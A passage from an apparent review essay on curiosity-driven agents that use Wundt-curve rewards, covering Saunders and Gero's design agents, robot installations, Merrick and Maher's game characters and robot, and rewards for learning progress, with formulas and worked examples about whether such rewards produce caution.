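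No society met this standard. Modularity rose to between 0.35 and 0.37 within the first 100 steps, then fell and settled below 0.1 after about 2,000 steps. In a society of 100 agents, the network diagram showed four distinct clusters around central agents, but modularity peaked at only 0.32 before dropping below 0.1. A control society of 20 agents with identical preferences had the lowest modularity, which suggests that different preferences contribute to the division.

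This is some evidence that the original cliques depended on having two preset groups. It isn't conclusive, because Motz's agents chose recipients at random and the network data included both failed and successful attempts to interest another agent. If the failures counted as links, the network would gradually fill with links regardless of what the agents liked. A network made only of credit payments would show cliques more accurately.

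Motz also made the aversive arm go below zero by weighting punishment 1.2 times as heavily as reward. The thesis describes a scale of interest down to −1, but with this formula interest can never fall below −0.2. On a novelty scale from 0 to 1, an agent that prefers 0.5 has an interest of about −0.17 in the strangest images. An agent that prefers 0.86 still has a slightly positive interest in them, about 0.09, so the most radical agents are never averse to anything. The novelty scale also moves, because the program sets its top at the 99th percentile of recent novelty scores. Even if all the images became more alike, some would still count as extremely strange. The larger study's control runs did not include a society without punishment, so they did not test the effect of the aversive arm either.

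### Why conservative agents did slightly better

Saunders and Gero also ran societies in which the outliers were closer to the majority. In these, conservative agents fared slightly better than radical ones. Saunders and Gero remarked that it may be better to err on the side of caution. An agent that cannot match its audience's taste exactly would do better to make work that is slightly too familiar than work that is slightly too strange.

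A symmetrical hedonic function does not explain this advantage, but at least two features of the simulation could. One is that an image may look newer to a recipient than to its maker, because the maker has seen the images that led up to it and adjusted its memory to them, while the recipient may have seen only a few. Suppose an agent makes an image with a novelty of 9 by its own measure, and the image is 2 units newer to everyone else. Its novelty for the majority is then 11, which is their peak. An image with a novelty of 13 to a more radical maker would have a novelty of 15 for the majority, well down the aversive arm of the curve.

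The other possibility is that radical agents send out fewer images, which gives them fewer chances to earn credit. Agents send out only the images they find interesting. A small change to a formula often produces an image similar to the previous one, so a conservative agent can find satisfying images through small changes, while a radical agent may need many attempts to make something new enough to interest it. Under the first explanation, radical agents would earn less credit per image, whereas under the second they would send out fewer images but earn about the same credit for each. Recording both the number of images sent out and the credit per image would help to distinguish the two explanations.

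In this simulation, "caution" means staying close to the taste of one's peers. Nothing can injure an agent, destroy its memory or stop it from working, and the agents judge images only by their novelty, not by whether they are ugly, false or dangerous. Saunders and Gero chose the conservative agent's preferred novelty value before the run, so the agent isn't avoiding a risk that it foresees. It would keep the same preference even if its peers never rewarded it.

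One could remove agents that earn too little credit. A slightly conservative preference might then help an agent survive, and an observer could reasonably call it a safe strategy, but it would be safe only while it suited the audience's taste. In a society where most agents preferred a novelty of 19, the agent that preferred 3 would probably be among the first removed.

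## Curious agents in language games, galleries and robot installations

The agents in the Digital Clockwork Muse had no bodies, and their interest affected only which images they kept and sent on. In later work, Saunders and his colleagues put curious agents in a simulated gallery, gave them words for ordering designs from one another, and eventually built them as robots with motors and tools. The robots matter most to the question of caution because a curious agent with a tool can break things.

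### Visitors in a simulated gallery

The gallery simulation grew out of the doorway study. Gero (2004) explains in *Situated Design Computing* that the doorway study's pedestrian model also includes attraction to people or objects, such as family members or posters. In a crowd of 40, a door 5 units wide caused congestion. With two such doors, each stream of people mostly kept to one of them, although no rule required this.

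The curious agent was the designer that watched these pedestrians, who were not curious themselves. *Curious agents and situated design evaluations* (Saunders and Gero, 2005) describes a simulated art gallery from 2004 in which the curious agents evaluate the exhibition themselves. Gero describes curiosity as what motivates everything such an agent does.

Curiosity fits most naturally into the force that pulls a walker toward attractive objects. A poster might attract all walkers equally, but a painting would attract each curious visitor according to their interest in it. As the visitor looks, the painting becomes familiar and its pull weakens, until another painting pulls harder and the visitor moves on.

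Saunders and Gero used the agents to evaluate how a curator had put an exhibition together. Because the agents learn, each agent's evaluation depends on its own experience. Gero objects to conventional design software partly because it gives the same result no matter who runs a computation or when. This would be a serious limitation in evaluating an exhibition, since people's response to a picture depends on what they have already seen.

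Suppose a simulated visitor knows only realistic landscapes and is about to see a half-abstract picture and a fully abstract one. On the Spirograph agent's scale, the half-abstract picture is 11 units from both the landscapes and the abstract picture, and the abstract picture is 19 units from the landscapes. The visitor has the illustrative curve that peaks at 11 and remembers every picture it sees. If it sees the half-abstract picture first, both pictures interest it strongly, and its interest in the two totals about 1.9. In the opposite order, the abstract picture hardly interests it, and the total is about 1.0. Without the aversive arm, the total would be about 2.0 in either order, so in this example only a visitor with an aversive arm could help the curator decide which picture to hang first.

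Saunders and Gero cite Berlyne's *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, and their earlier design agents used a hedonic function, so the gallery agents probably had a Wundt curve too. If so, a visitor would find a very strange painting uninteresting and walk past it, and the curator could respond by hanging a moderately novel one.

The model includes something like caution in the force that pushes walkers away from walls and other people. A walker steers away from a wall before hitting it and doesn't have to learn this from a collision. The force depends on distance in the room, not on how familiar the wall is. Simulated visitors therefore don't need the Wundt curve to avoid collisions, and a visitor strongly attracted to a painting still needs these other forces to keep it from walking into someone.

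### Ordering designs in an ambiguous language

If a client asks for a "soft" chair, one designer may bring a padded chair and another a chair with rounded corners. The rounded one may be better than what the client had in mind. In *Exploring Conceptual Space in Language Games Using Hedonic Functions*, Zhang and Saunders (2014) simulated such exchanges to study how ambiguous language can lead a group to new concepts.

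Their objects have two features, color and shape, each with one of 11 values between 0 and 1. This gives 121 possible objects, and the simulation starts with 50 chosen at random. Six agents describe the objects in two-letter utterances, with one letter for each feature. For example, an object with color 0.2 and shape 0.3 might be called "ha".

The agents first develop a vocabulary through a guessing game that the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995. A speaker describes one of eight objects, and a listener guesses which one. A correct guess strengthens the association between the utterance and the object's category in both agents. After a wrong guess, the listener weakens the association it used and forms a new one. Once more than 60 percent of guesses succeed, the agents start a generation game, in which one agent is the client and the other five are designers. The client states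 a requirement, the designers offer objects they associate with it, and the client chooses among them.

Zhang and Saunders cloned the trained agents into four groups with the same vocabulary and ran 1,000 rounds of the generation game with each. The groups differed in where the client used the Wundt curve.

| Group | Client's requirement | Client's choice of design |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two words combined at random | The design most similar to the client's idea |
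| B | Two words combined at random | The most interesting design |
| C | The most interesting of several combinations | The design most similar to the client's idea |
| D | The most interesting of several combinations | The most interesting design |

The novelty of a design is the distance between its features and those of the object the client had in mind. The curve peaks at designs that are similar to this object but different from it, and it can fall below zero. For a requirement, the client counts how often each word occurs in the associations formed so far, turns each count into an interest value, and adds these values. This is Berlyne's frequency measure, which the Spirograph agent used only indirectly.

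Adding the values lets the client pick a requirement with a strange word on the aversive arm of the Wundt curve, as long as the other word is interesting enough. For example, two words with interest values of 0.9 and −0.2 score 0.7 together, while two words with 0.3 each score 0.6.

Choosing interesting designs had the clearest effect on exploration. Agents in group B explored more new objects and formed more associations between objects and utterances than those in group A, and the increase was especially sharp for the client. When the client also chose interesting requirements, as in group D, it formed fewer associations than the client in group A. The designers in group D formed slightly more than those in group A but fewer than those in group B.

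Group D had the highest maximum degree, the number of links at the best-connected point in an agent's network of words and objects. Its client kept returning to a small set of words, which acquired many meanings. Zhang and Saunders summarize the result as "less is more" and suggest that more connections may lead to more new concepts. Their counts give this idea only limited support, because group B had fewer connections per word and explored more.

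The gain in group B may not come from the shape of the Wundt curve, either. The client in group B can accept the best match even when it falls outside the intended category, whereas the client in group A always rejects such a match. Any rule that let the client accept a different object, including a random choice, might have increased the number of objects explored. Isolating the effect of the curve's aversive arm would require another group whose client always prefers the most novel design.

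The part of the curve below zero has a clearer role here than in the Spirograph program. If every design has a negative interest value, the client rejects them all and the round fails. A client whose curve never fell below zero could always accept the design with the highest value. After a failed round, the designers in group A also weaken the associations they used. Group B differs only in how the client selects designs, so its designers should gradually learn not to offer designs the client finds too strange.

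The risk of forgetting, which helps justify the aversive arm for agents with self-organizing maps, is also smaller here. Zhang and Saunders used adaptive resonance theory networks, which keep their existing categories and add a new one when an input is too unfamiliar, so a strange design needn't make the client forget anything. The game involves no physical risk, and the only consequence of a rejected design is a failed round.

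### Robots that exchange songs

Robots encounter sounds and materials that their designers have not reduced to two features. In 2010, Saunders, Gemeinboeck and colleagues presented *Curious Whispers*, a small society of robots that make and share songs. *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems* (Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck, 2013) describes a second version and how people interacted with it.

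Each mobile robot has microphones, speakers and a movable plastic hood. It listens to a song, judges its novelty and value, and composes a variation if it values the song. To rehearse, it closes its hood and listens to itself play, so that it evaluates its own song with the same equipment it uses for everyone else's. It performs the songs it finds interesting to the other robots and to people, who can answer on a three-button synthesizer.

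Saunders and colleagues describe interest in terms of novelty and value, without a preferred level of novelty. A song that doesn't interest a robot has no further effect on what it plays, but the song could be uninteresting because it is too familiar or because it has little value. Very strange songs are also hard to produce. One participant worked out that the robots respond to songs of exactly eight notes. If each of the three buttons plays one note and timing doesn't matter, a person can play only 3⁸ = 6,561 different songs.

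In the studies, six people each first spent two to four minutes with one robot. Two then interacted alone with a group of three robots, and the other four did so in pairs. Most participants tried to teach a robot a simple song, though one started copying the robot instead. Several learned to take turns, and some took the opening and closing of the robot's hood as a cue for when to play. The two who faced the group alone found it hard to tell which robot they were interacting with.

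These studies examined how people understood the robots, and nobody varied the strangeness of the songs to see when a robot would stop responding. A participant whose song got no response might think it was too unusual when it was only one note short. The robots' interest in a song was unrelated to physical risk, since a song cannot damage a robot. The robots moved about on a table during the group sessions, but being near the edge would not have changed their interest in a song.

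Saunders and colleagues trace this kind of machine back to MusiColour, which Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built in 1953. It accompanied musicians with colored lights, and when a rhythm became too predictable, it entered a state of "boredom" and sought more stimulating ones. In Wu's terms, this is Avoidance of Boredom without Avoidance of Anxiety.

### Robots in the gallery wall

In *Zwischenräume*, an early version of the gallery installation, a small group of robots inside the walls used motorized hammers to change the walls and then studied the results. *Accomplice* (Saunders and Gemeinboeck, 2014) describes a later installation with robots between a gallery's existing wall and a temporary wall built to look like it. Each robot moves along a horizontal rail of 7 to 8 meters and a vertical slide of 2 meters. It carries a motorized punch, a camera and a microphone that picks up the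 other robots' knocks. Two robots can share a wall, so one can make holes in the other's territory.

The robot uses the distribution of colors in an image to recognize where it is, picks out individual shapes, and compares successive frames to detect motion. A self-organizing map measures how similar the images are. The robot then computes interest from novelty and surprise. Novelty is the difference between an image and all previous images, so a new color or shape scores highly. Surprise is how unexpected an image is in a known situation, such as near a familiar landmark or after a particular action. A familiar shape can therefore be surprising if it appears where the robot expected bare wall.

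The interest value serves as the reward in Q-learning, a method for estimating how much future reward an action will bring. If the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and ends up in situation *s′*, it updates its estimate *Q* as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *β* is the learning rate, *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available next. Suppose punching the wall brings no immediate reward, but moving the camera to the new hole brings a reward of 0.8 for the resulting image. With *γ* = 0.9, the value of punching rises toward 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the robot learns to make holes that it can then look at.

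This reward has no aversive arm. Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe a model that determines what is "different enough to be interesting", which sets a lower limit on novelty but no upper one. The robots keep piercing the wall, often along the ragged edges of existing holes, and eventually threaten its structural integrity. They also learn to move slightly between punches, which lets them work the plasterboard more effectively. Damage therefore tends to increase the reward, which includes no penalty for weakening the wall.

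Once the holes are large enough, the robots can see the visitors and study them as part of their surroundings. Visitors walk slowly along the wall, peer into the holes and try to get the robots to notice them. The robots soon lose interest and go back to piercing the wall. With this reward, that is probably because visitors quickly become familiar, rather than because they are too strange, as the Wundt curve might suggest. Saunders and Gemeinboeck planned to record the robots' actions together with the visitors' movements at exhibitions in Britain and China, which could help test this explanation.

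Visitors who peer in through the holes are close to a motorized punch, and the reward function neither penalizes injuring them nor gives the robot a reason to keep the punch away. It does reward the robot for keeping its camera on a face at a hole, because the face is a new image. Any protection for visitors had to come from something else, such as the tool's limited reach or gallery supervision.

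A Wundt curve would probably not have stopped the robot from destroying the wall. Suppose one punch changes the robot's view by 11 units and the collapse of a whole panel changes it by 19. The robot would prefer the single punch under the illustrative curve. But it would soon get used to the hole, and the next punch would again produce a moderately novel view, so it could take the panel apart one hole at a time. It would also have to see a panel collapse, or something similar, before Q-learning could lower the value of the actions that led to it.

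## Merrick and Maher's game characters and robot

The robots in the gallery wall also used Q-learning with interest as the reward, but their interest had no upper limit on novelty. Some years earlier, Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher had combined reinforcement learning with a full Wundt curve for characters in online role-playing games. Maher supervised Merrick's doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, *Modelling Motivation for Experience-Based Attention Focus in Reinforcement Learning* (Merrick, 2007). In the acknowledgements, Merrick writes that Maher introduced her to Gero, who showed her Saunders's work. She adapted her characters' hedonic function from Saunders's.

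Merrick and Maher call their approach motivated reinforcement learning. The intrinsic reward, which they call motivation, can add to a task reward or replace it. Their characters have no task reward, so they learn a behavior only because it is interesting.

### From events to rewards

A blacksmith in an online game typically stands in one place and repeats a few gestures. Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, attributes this to fixed rules, which designers write before players start changing the world. Ordinary reinforcement learning would let a character improve at a skill, but only one the designer had chosen. For example, a guard could learn a patrol route if the designer attached a reward to each place along it, but the designer would have to know the layout in advance. A guard whose reward was interest could find a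 route without the designer knowing the layout, and could change it when players changed what there was to see.

After each action, the character turns what happened into a reward:

1. It subtracts the previous state of the world from the current one. The difference is an event. If the character picks up a pick, the event is "one more pick carried, one fewer pick lying about".
2. It finds the closest prototype on a self-organizing map of events. Each prototype has its own novelty value, which falls while events match it and recovers while they don't.
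3. It converts this novelty into interest with the Wundt curve.
4. Q-learning uses the interest as the reward for the action that produced the event.

The map in the second step comes from robotics. In *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot*, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro built a filter that learned what a robot's sonar scans normally looked like and highlighted the unusual ones. The filter could also forget, so a rarely seen stimulus became novel again.

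In the Spirograph program, novelty was the distance to the closest prototype. Merrick and Maher's characters use that distance only to decide which prototype an event belongs to. Novelty then depends mainly on two of Berlyne's three measures, how often and how recently the character has encountered events of that kind. An event unlike any before it may even count as familiar if its closest prototype is already familiar.

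### Stanley's model of habituation

The rule for the rise and fall of novelty comes from a model of habituation that J. C. Stanley published in 1976:

τ dN/dt = α(N₀ − N) − S

*N* is the current novelty and *N₀* its starting value. *S* is the stimulus, which we can take as 1 while events match the prototype and 0 otherwise. The term α(N₀ − N) raises novelty back toward its starting value, and does so faster the further novelty has fallen. The stimulus lowers novelty. A larger τ makes both changes slower.

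If *N₀* and *S* are both 1 and the event keeps occurring, the solution is

N(t) = (1 − 1/α) + (1/α) exp(−αt/τ)

Merrick used α = 1.05 and two values of τ, one of which was 3.3. With τ = 3.3, novelty starts at 1, drops to about 0.55 after 2 time units and approaches a floor of 1 − 1/1.05, or just under 0.05. It falls slightly faster in a program that updates in whole steps, reaching 0.70 after one step and 0.49 after two.

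The hedonic function is the same difference of two sigmoids that Saunders used. In the game experiments, both sigmoids had a maximum of 1 and their midpoints were at novelties of 0.25 and 0.75, so the preferred novelty was 0.5. Combining this curve with Stanley's equation gives how the reward for an event changes as the character encounters it repeatedly.

| Time | Novelty | Interest |
|---|---|---|
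| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

At first the event is too novel to interest the character. Interest peaks after a little more than 2 time units, and then the event becomes boring. Because the two sigmoids have equal maxima and slopes, the character is indifferent rather than averse to very strange events.

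Merrick writes that the low interest at high novelty "can be thought of as caution in unfamiliar situations". This caution is brief, because interest in a recurring event passes one half after about one time unit, whether or not the event did any damage. Her practical reason for making interest fall at high novelty has more to do with confusion. Players do unpredictable things, and the resulting events are highly novel, but a character usually has little to learn from them. The curve suits this purpose because it gives almost no reward for an event that happens only once.

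Once a character stops meeting an event, its novelty recovers. The second value of τ in the game experiments was 14.3. If it governs recovery, as the second constant does in Merrick's later robot, a thoroughly boring event needs about 9 time units of absence to return to peak interest. After about 18 it has become half as interesting again, this time because it is growing strange. (The same would happen to anything the character avoided.)

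Because novelty recovers, a character can also repeat some events without getting bored. If an event occurs in one time unit out of every four, then on the same assumptions its novelty ends up varying between about 0.38 and 0.50, and interest stays above 0.9 indefinitely. This reward therefore encourages short routines that repeat each event once its novelty has recovered. Merrick hoped for this kind of rhythmic behavior and expected that larger values of τ might allow longer routines, but she warned that designers would have to tune the constants for each environment.

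*A Review of the Relationship between Novelty, Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Dhakan and colleagues, 2017), which Merrick co-wrote, lists the main features of habituation in animals. The response declines exponentially with repetition, recovers after a break, and declines faster when the stimulus is weak or the intervals are short. It can also return when a different stimulus intervenes. Stanley's equation reproduces the exponential decline and the recovery, and short intervals speed up habituation because they leave less time to recover. But the equation makes novelty decline more slowly, not faster, when the stimulus is weak. If *S* is 0.5 rather than 1, novelty falls half as fast at first and never gets below about 0.52. This doesn't matter for an agent whose *S* is always 0 or 1, but if a designer used the loudness of a sound as *S*, the agent would get used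 to loud noises sooner than to quiet ones.

### A village with a mine and a forest

Merrick and Maher first demonstrated their characters in Second Life, an online virtual world. To measure what such characters learn, Merrick simulated a small village with 52 states and 24 actions. One part has a mine and a smithy, where a character can dig iron ore, smelt it and forge weapons. The other has a forest and a carpenter's shop, where it can cut timber and make furniture. Attempts to use a tool succeed nine times out of ten.

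A task in this setting is any event that the character can bring about again. Merrick counted a task as learned when the character needed a roughly constant number of actions to repeat it. More exactly, she took the last 20 completions, with action counts *a₁* to *a₂₀* and mean *ā*, and required

σ = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / 19 ) < 2

Behavioral variety is the number of tasks a character has learned in this sense. The behavioral complexity of a task is *ā*, the average number of actions in the cycle that repeats it.

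She compared three characters. One used interest as its reward, one used a combination of interest and competence, and the third was a baseline whose reward had no basis in psychology. At each step, the baseline character had a one in a thousand chance of adopting the current event as its goal. It received a reward of 1 whenever that event happened and 0 otherwise, until it adopted another goal. Each character ran 20 times for 50,000 steps.

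Both motivated characters learned about 20 of the 53 possible tasks, compared with about five for the baseline. Their most complex tasks took significantly more than five actions, the minimum for forging weapons, which is the longest single task in the village. Merrick concludes that the characters combined several tasks into one routine. That seems likely, since interest can reward several events in the same period, but the measure is based on consistency, not efficiency, so a character that always took a detour on the way to the forge would also score above five.

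Two characters with identical programs and interest as their reward developed different habits. One mostly mined ore and forged weapons, while the other mostly cut timber and worked at the lathe, though nobody had programmed either to be a blacksmith or a carpenter. In *Curious Characters for Multiuser Games*, Merrick and Maher (2009) present this as an advantage for designers, who can fill a world with copies of one agent and let their experiences set them apart.

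None of the three characters isolates the effect of the curve's falling side. The baseline has no measure of novelty, so its poor performance shows that some memory of past events helps. A character whose reward was simply the novelty value might have done as well as the interest-seeking one.

### The monsters

In a second experiment, the village changed halfway through a 100,000-step run. Monsters appeared and damaged the forge and the lathe, which stopped producing anything. A character could kill a monster by using its pick or axe nearby, but a new one appeared once the character walked away. After the change, twelve tasks were possible, including four from the old village, so Merrick called a character adaptable only if it learned significantly more than four further tasks.

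The two motivated characters had stopped learning new tasks well before the change. Afterward they learned between 7 and 12 more. The baseline character learned about two tasks, and it was unclear whether those were new.

Of all the experiments with Wundt-curve agents so far, this one comes closest to a test of caution, because something that looks like a threat arrives without warning. Merrick describes one character, motivated by interest and competence, that had spent most of its life cutting timber and making furniture. By the end of the next 25,000 steps it had become a monster-killer, whereas a wary character would presumably have kept its distance. Its new routine had four actions: kill the monster at the smithy, walk to the carpenter's shop, kill the monster there, and walk back. Each walk happens once every four actions, the same frequency that kept an event near its peak in the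 example above. Killing happens every second action, so it would be less interesting than the walks.

Merrick mentions running away from a monster among the tasks that the characters learned. The reward for running away is the same kind as for every other task, and is not based on fear. The character is rewarded for a change in what it sees, as long as that change is moderately novel. To get the reward again, it has to go back to a monster.

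The monsters damage equipment, but Merrick describes no way for them to injure the character, so the monster-killer was not being reckless either. She says her models suit support characters such as merchants and craftsmen but become problematic for enemies, which can die, because trial and error in dangerous situations "can prove terminal". She proposes adding simulated bodily variables to virtual animals to support self-preservation, and suggests evolving enemies over generations, so that a population can learn from the destruction of one of its members.

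*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, an extended abstract, applies the same two functions, Stanley's model and the Wundt curve, to a virtual meeting room that adapts to the people in it. Curiosity selects which examples of human behavior the room should learn from. The room does not experiment on its occupants, since learning by trial and error would be inappropriate. This different kind of caution comes from the choice of learning method, and the Wundt curve is unchanged.

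### Interest and competence

The third reward in these experiments adds a motive to get better at things. After each update, the character measures how much its estimate of an action's value has changed:

ΔQ = |Qₜ(s, a) − Qₜ₋₁(s, a)|

A large change means that the character is still poor at predicting what the action will lead to. For each kind of event, the character keeps the largest error since the event last occurred and passes it through a second Wundt curve, which peaks at moderate error. The reward is the larger of interest and competence. A character can therefore keep working at a task that has become boring but that it hasn't quite mastered.

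After the monsters arrived, characters with this reward learned significantly more new tasks than those with interest alone. Merrick attributes this to their preference for tasks they were not yet good at. But she had also changed these characters' interest curve, adding an aversion to highly familiar tasks so that competence would have more influence than interest. That aversion might also have led them to learn new tasks, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

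In her thesis, Merrick found the same advantage across a wider set of tests. Competence-motivated agents adapted faster to change and coped better with complex environments. She also tested agents that could store a learned behavior and recall it later. These did better on tasks that required long sequences of actions, but the plain version described above adapted fastest.

### A crab made of Lego

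A simulated village has clearly defined states and events, but robots have noisy sensors, so one would expect the falling side of the Wundt curve to be more useful for robots. An agent that seeks maximum novelty could attend to a faulty sensor forever, whereas one that prefers moderate novelty should lose interest in random readings.

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, tested this on a Lego Mindstorms robot that looks a bit like a crab. One motor drives its left legs and another its right legs, and each motor can run forward, run backward or stop. The robot senses the position and movement of both motors, and an accelerometer measures its acceleration and tilt. It uses a network instead of a self-organizing map. The network starts empty and adds a new category whenever the sensor readings are too far from all existing ones.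 The robot assigns novelty to these categories, which represent postures, rather than to changes as in the games.

The four versions of the robot differed only in their reward:

- The novelty-seeking robot was rewarded according to Stanley's equation, with the most reward for the least familiar postures.
- The interest-seeking robot passed the same novelty value through a Wundt curve.
- The competence-seeking robot received 1 for postures that it reached repeatedly while still learning about them, and −1 otherwise. Unlike novelty, competence does not fade or recover while a posture is absent.
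- The random robot received a random number between −1 and 1.

Each version ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. The agents always chose the action with the highest estimated value and never took random actions to explore, so any exploration had to come from the reward.

Merrick judged them by their behavior cycles, sequences of postures that the robot went through and then repeated in full at least once. To find them, she computed the distance between the sensor readings at every pair of moments in a run and looked for unbroken stretches of near-matches. Stability is the share of time that the robot spends in such cycles:

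stability = total duration of all cycles / length of the period

If the cycles fill 1,600 of 4,000 steps, stability is 0.4. The number of different cycles measures the variety of the robot's behavior, and their length measures its complexity. She also counted the categories each robot created, as a sign of how much it had explored.

| Reward | Most common cycle length | Use of cycles |
|---|---|---|
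| Novelty | 3 actions | Short bouts, with up to three returns to a cycle |
| Interest | 2 actions | Short bouts, with up to three returns to a cycle |
| Competence | 2 actions | Longer bouts, usually one per cycle |
| Random | 1 action | Mostly holding a posture |

All three motivated robots were significantly more stable than the random one, although they spent more than half their time outside any cycle. Merrick found no statistically significant difference among the three in stability or number of different cycles. Each created around 300 categories. The interest-seeking robot stood out mainly for a few very long cycles, of up to 106 postures, which it repeated two or three times to no apparent purpose.

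So the falling side of the curve made hardly any measurable difference, even in the noisy setting where it was supposed to be needed. Merrick's explanation is that noise doesn't recur, so the robot can't learn how to reproduce a random sensor reading that it found rewarding. If she is right, the learning algorithm already filtered out much of the noise that designers had wanted the Wundt curve to remove.

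Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to the comparison missing from the work on design agents, between the same agent with and without a penalty for high novelty. With five runs per robot, only a large difference would have shown up, so the failure to find one is not enough to support Merrick's conclusion that novelty-based reward is "at least as effective" as interest. She also did not vary the amount of noise. The Wundt curve changed the reward for familiar postures as well as for strange ones, which turned out to matter much more.

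### The robot that never moved

The robot's interest curve was lopsided. Strange postures got low values, but the most familiar ones got the lowest, which Merrick describes as an aversive response to stimuli of very low novelty.

When she took it out and used an ordinary Wundt curve, which only approaches zero for familiar postures, the robot kept its starting posture for its entire lifetime. Untried actions had an estimated value of exactly zero. The reward for the starting posture fell as the posture became familiar, but it stayed slightly above zero, and the robot always chose the action with the highest estimated value.

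The constants from the game experiments give an idea of the size of the effect. The interest of a fully familiar event is there about 0.017. If the agent expects to receive this at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, standing still is worth

0.017 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.17

which is not much, but it beats zero. Once familiar postures have a negative value, the estimate for standing still eventually drops below zero, and the robot tries something else.

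The motionless robot had an excellent stability score because it spent all its time in a single cycle one posture long. Judged by that score alone, it could have seemed the best-behaved robot in the study. It was also, in a sense, the safest, although it had no sensitivity to danger. Most designers keep agents from getting stuck like this by having them act at random now and then, as the game characters did. Merrick preferred the aversion to familiar postures because it gives exploration some structure.

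The sign of the curve at low novelty determines whether the agent acts at all, and a negative value makes the robot less cautious. A robot that receives negative reward for familiar postures will leave a safe posture because it is familiar, and its reward does not depend on what happens next. Its accelerometer could register a fall as a change in tilt, but the fall would be treated as another unfamiliar posture, uninteresting at first and more interesting if it happened again.

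Merrick thought the results modest. The crab learned to lift and lower its legs, but none of the four rewards got it to walk. A simpler robot, with a single motor for all its legs, had learned to walk in a cycle of ten postures, using a variant of competence motivation that initially treated the robot as good at everything. With the same variant, the crab explored so widely, creating about 600 categories, that its early behavior never settled down. Merrick suspected that robots like this, unlike animals, lack a body whose condition depends on what they do. She suggested adding motives for energy, heat and mechanical balance to compete with curiosity. A motive for balance, for example, would discourage a robot from falling regardless of what curiosity rewarded.

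### Later agents

A limited search of research papers from 2024 to 2026 found no reinforcement-learning agent with an explicit Wundt curve as its reward, though it could have missed some, especially any described under another name. Recent papers discuss other kinds of reward. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bonuses for rarely visited states, bonuses for states that differ from earlier ones, and curiosity bonuses that fade as the agent masters a state. These usually supplement a task reward, so unlike the game characters, the agents don't have to rely on curiosity to direct everything they do.

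A simple member of this family shows the contrast with Merrick's characters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works through an example in which an agent that has already seen an observation *n* times receives

1 / √(n + 1)

for seeing it again. The first sighting earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. There is no falling side at high novelty, and the agent gets its largest reward at the moment when one of Merrick's characters would get almost nothing. Nor does the bonus recover when an observation stays away, so the agent has less reason to settle into a routine.

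The same paper also examines rewards for surprise, which again raise the problem of noise. Its agent can keep a random display switched on, and a surprise reward continues even when the agent knows the odds and has nothing left to learn. Merrick's explanation for the crab's indifference to noise would not apply here, because the agent can easily learn to produce this noise on demand. A Wundt curve might help, but only with a well-chosen peak. If the display shows four labels with equal probability, the average surprise is 2 bits at every step. A curve that peaks well below 2 bits would make the display unattractive, but one that peaks at 2 bits would make it as attractive as possible. The counting bonus avoids this problem and has no peak to adjust. After 400 observations of such a display, the agent has seen each label about a hundred times, and the bonus for another look is only about 0.1.

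## Rewards for learning progress and for middling difficulty

A random display can hold a surprise-seeking agent's attention forever because the agent never gets better at predicting it. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would lose interest in the display and in anything it had already mastered. Its interest could then fall at high novelty without its designer choosing a preferred level of novelty or subtracting a punishment from the reward.

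### From error to improvement

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, compare several rewards that an agent can compute from its own predictions. Let *E* be the prediction error, the distance between what the agent predicted and what then happened. The simplest reward grows with the error:

r = C E

where *C* is a constant. To make interest peak at a moderate error *E₀*, a designer can use

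r = C₁ exp(−C₂ (E − E₀)²)

This is a bell-shaped Wundt curve. It approaches zero on both sides without crossing it, so the agent is indifferent to very strange inputs but never averse to them. Oudeyer and Kaplan object that the designer has to set *E₀* by intuition. A single value may also suit only some of a robot's sensors, since an error of a given size can mean very different things for a camera image and a joint angle.

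Learning progress, the rate at which the prediction error falls, does not need *E₀*:

r = E(earlier) − E(now)

Suppose an agent can attend to three sources. It has mastered one, it can learn to predict another, and the last is pure noise.

| Source | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

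An agent that seeks large errors also begins with the learnable source, but once it has made some progress there, its prediction error is larger on the noise, so it moves to the noise. An agent that seeks progress stays with the learnable source until its predictions stop improving.

No curve over the error alone could produce these rewards. As the learnable source's error falls from 0.60 to 0.45, it passes through 0.50, the constant error of the noise source. At that point, any hedonic function of the error gives both sources the same reward.

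Progress can also be negative. If the learnable source changes and the error rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the reward is −0.10. The agent is then averse to the source, but only because its predictions are getting worse, which could also happen with a familiar source.

Whether this reward falls at high novelty depends on how the agent's error changes with practice. The next table shows the error for two sources, both starting at 0.60. For the quick source, each round of practice removes a quarter of the remaining error. For the slow one, the error barely falls at first, perhaps because the agent has to find out which of its sensor readings matter.

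| Round | Error, quick source | Progress | Error, slow source | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Reward from the slow source follows an inverted U as novelty increases. The quick source is most rewarding when it is most novel, and its reward declines as it becomes familiar. So a learning-progress reward falls at high novelty only where the most novel things are also things the agent cannot yet begin to learn.

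### Measuring improvement

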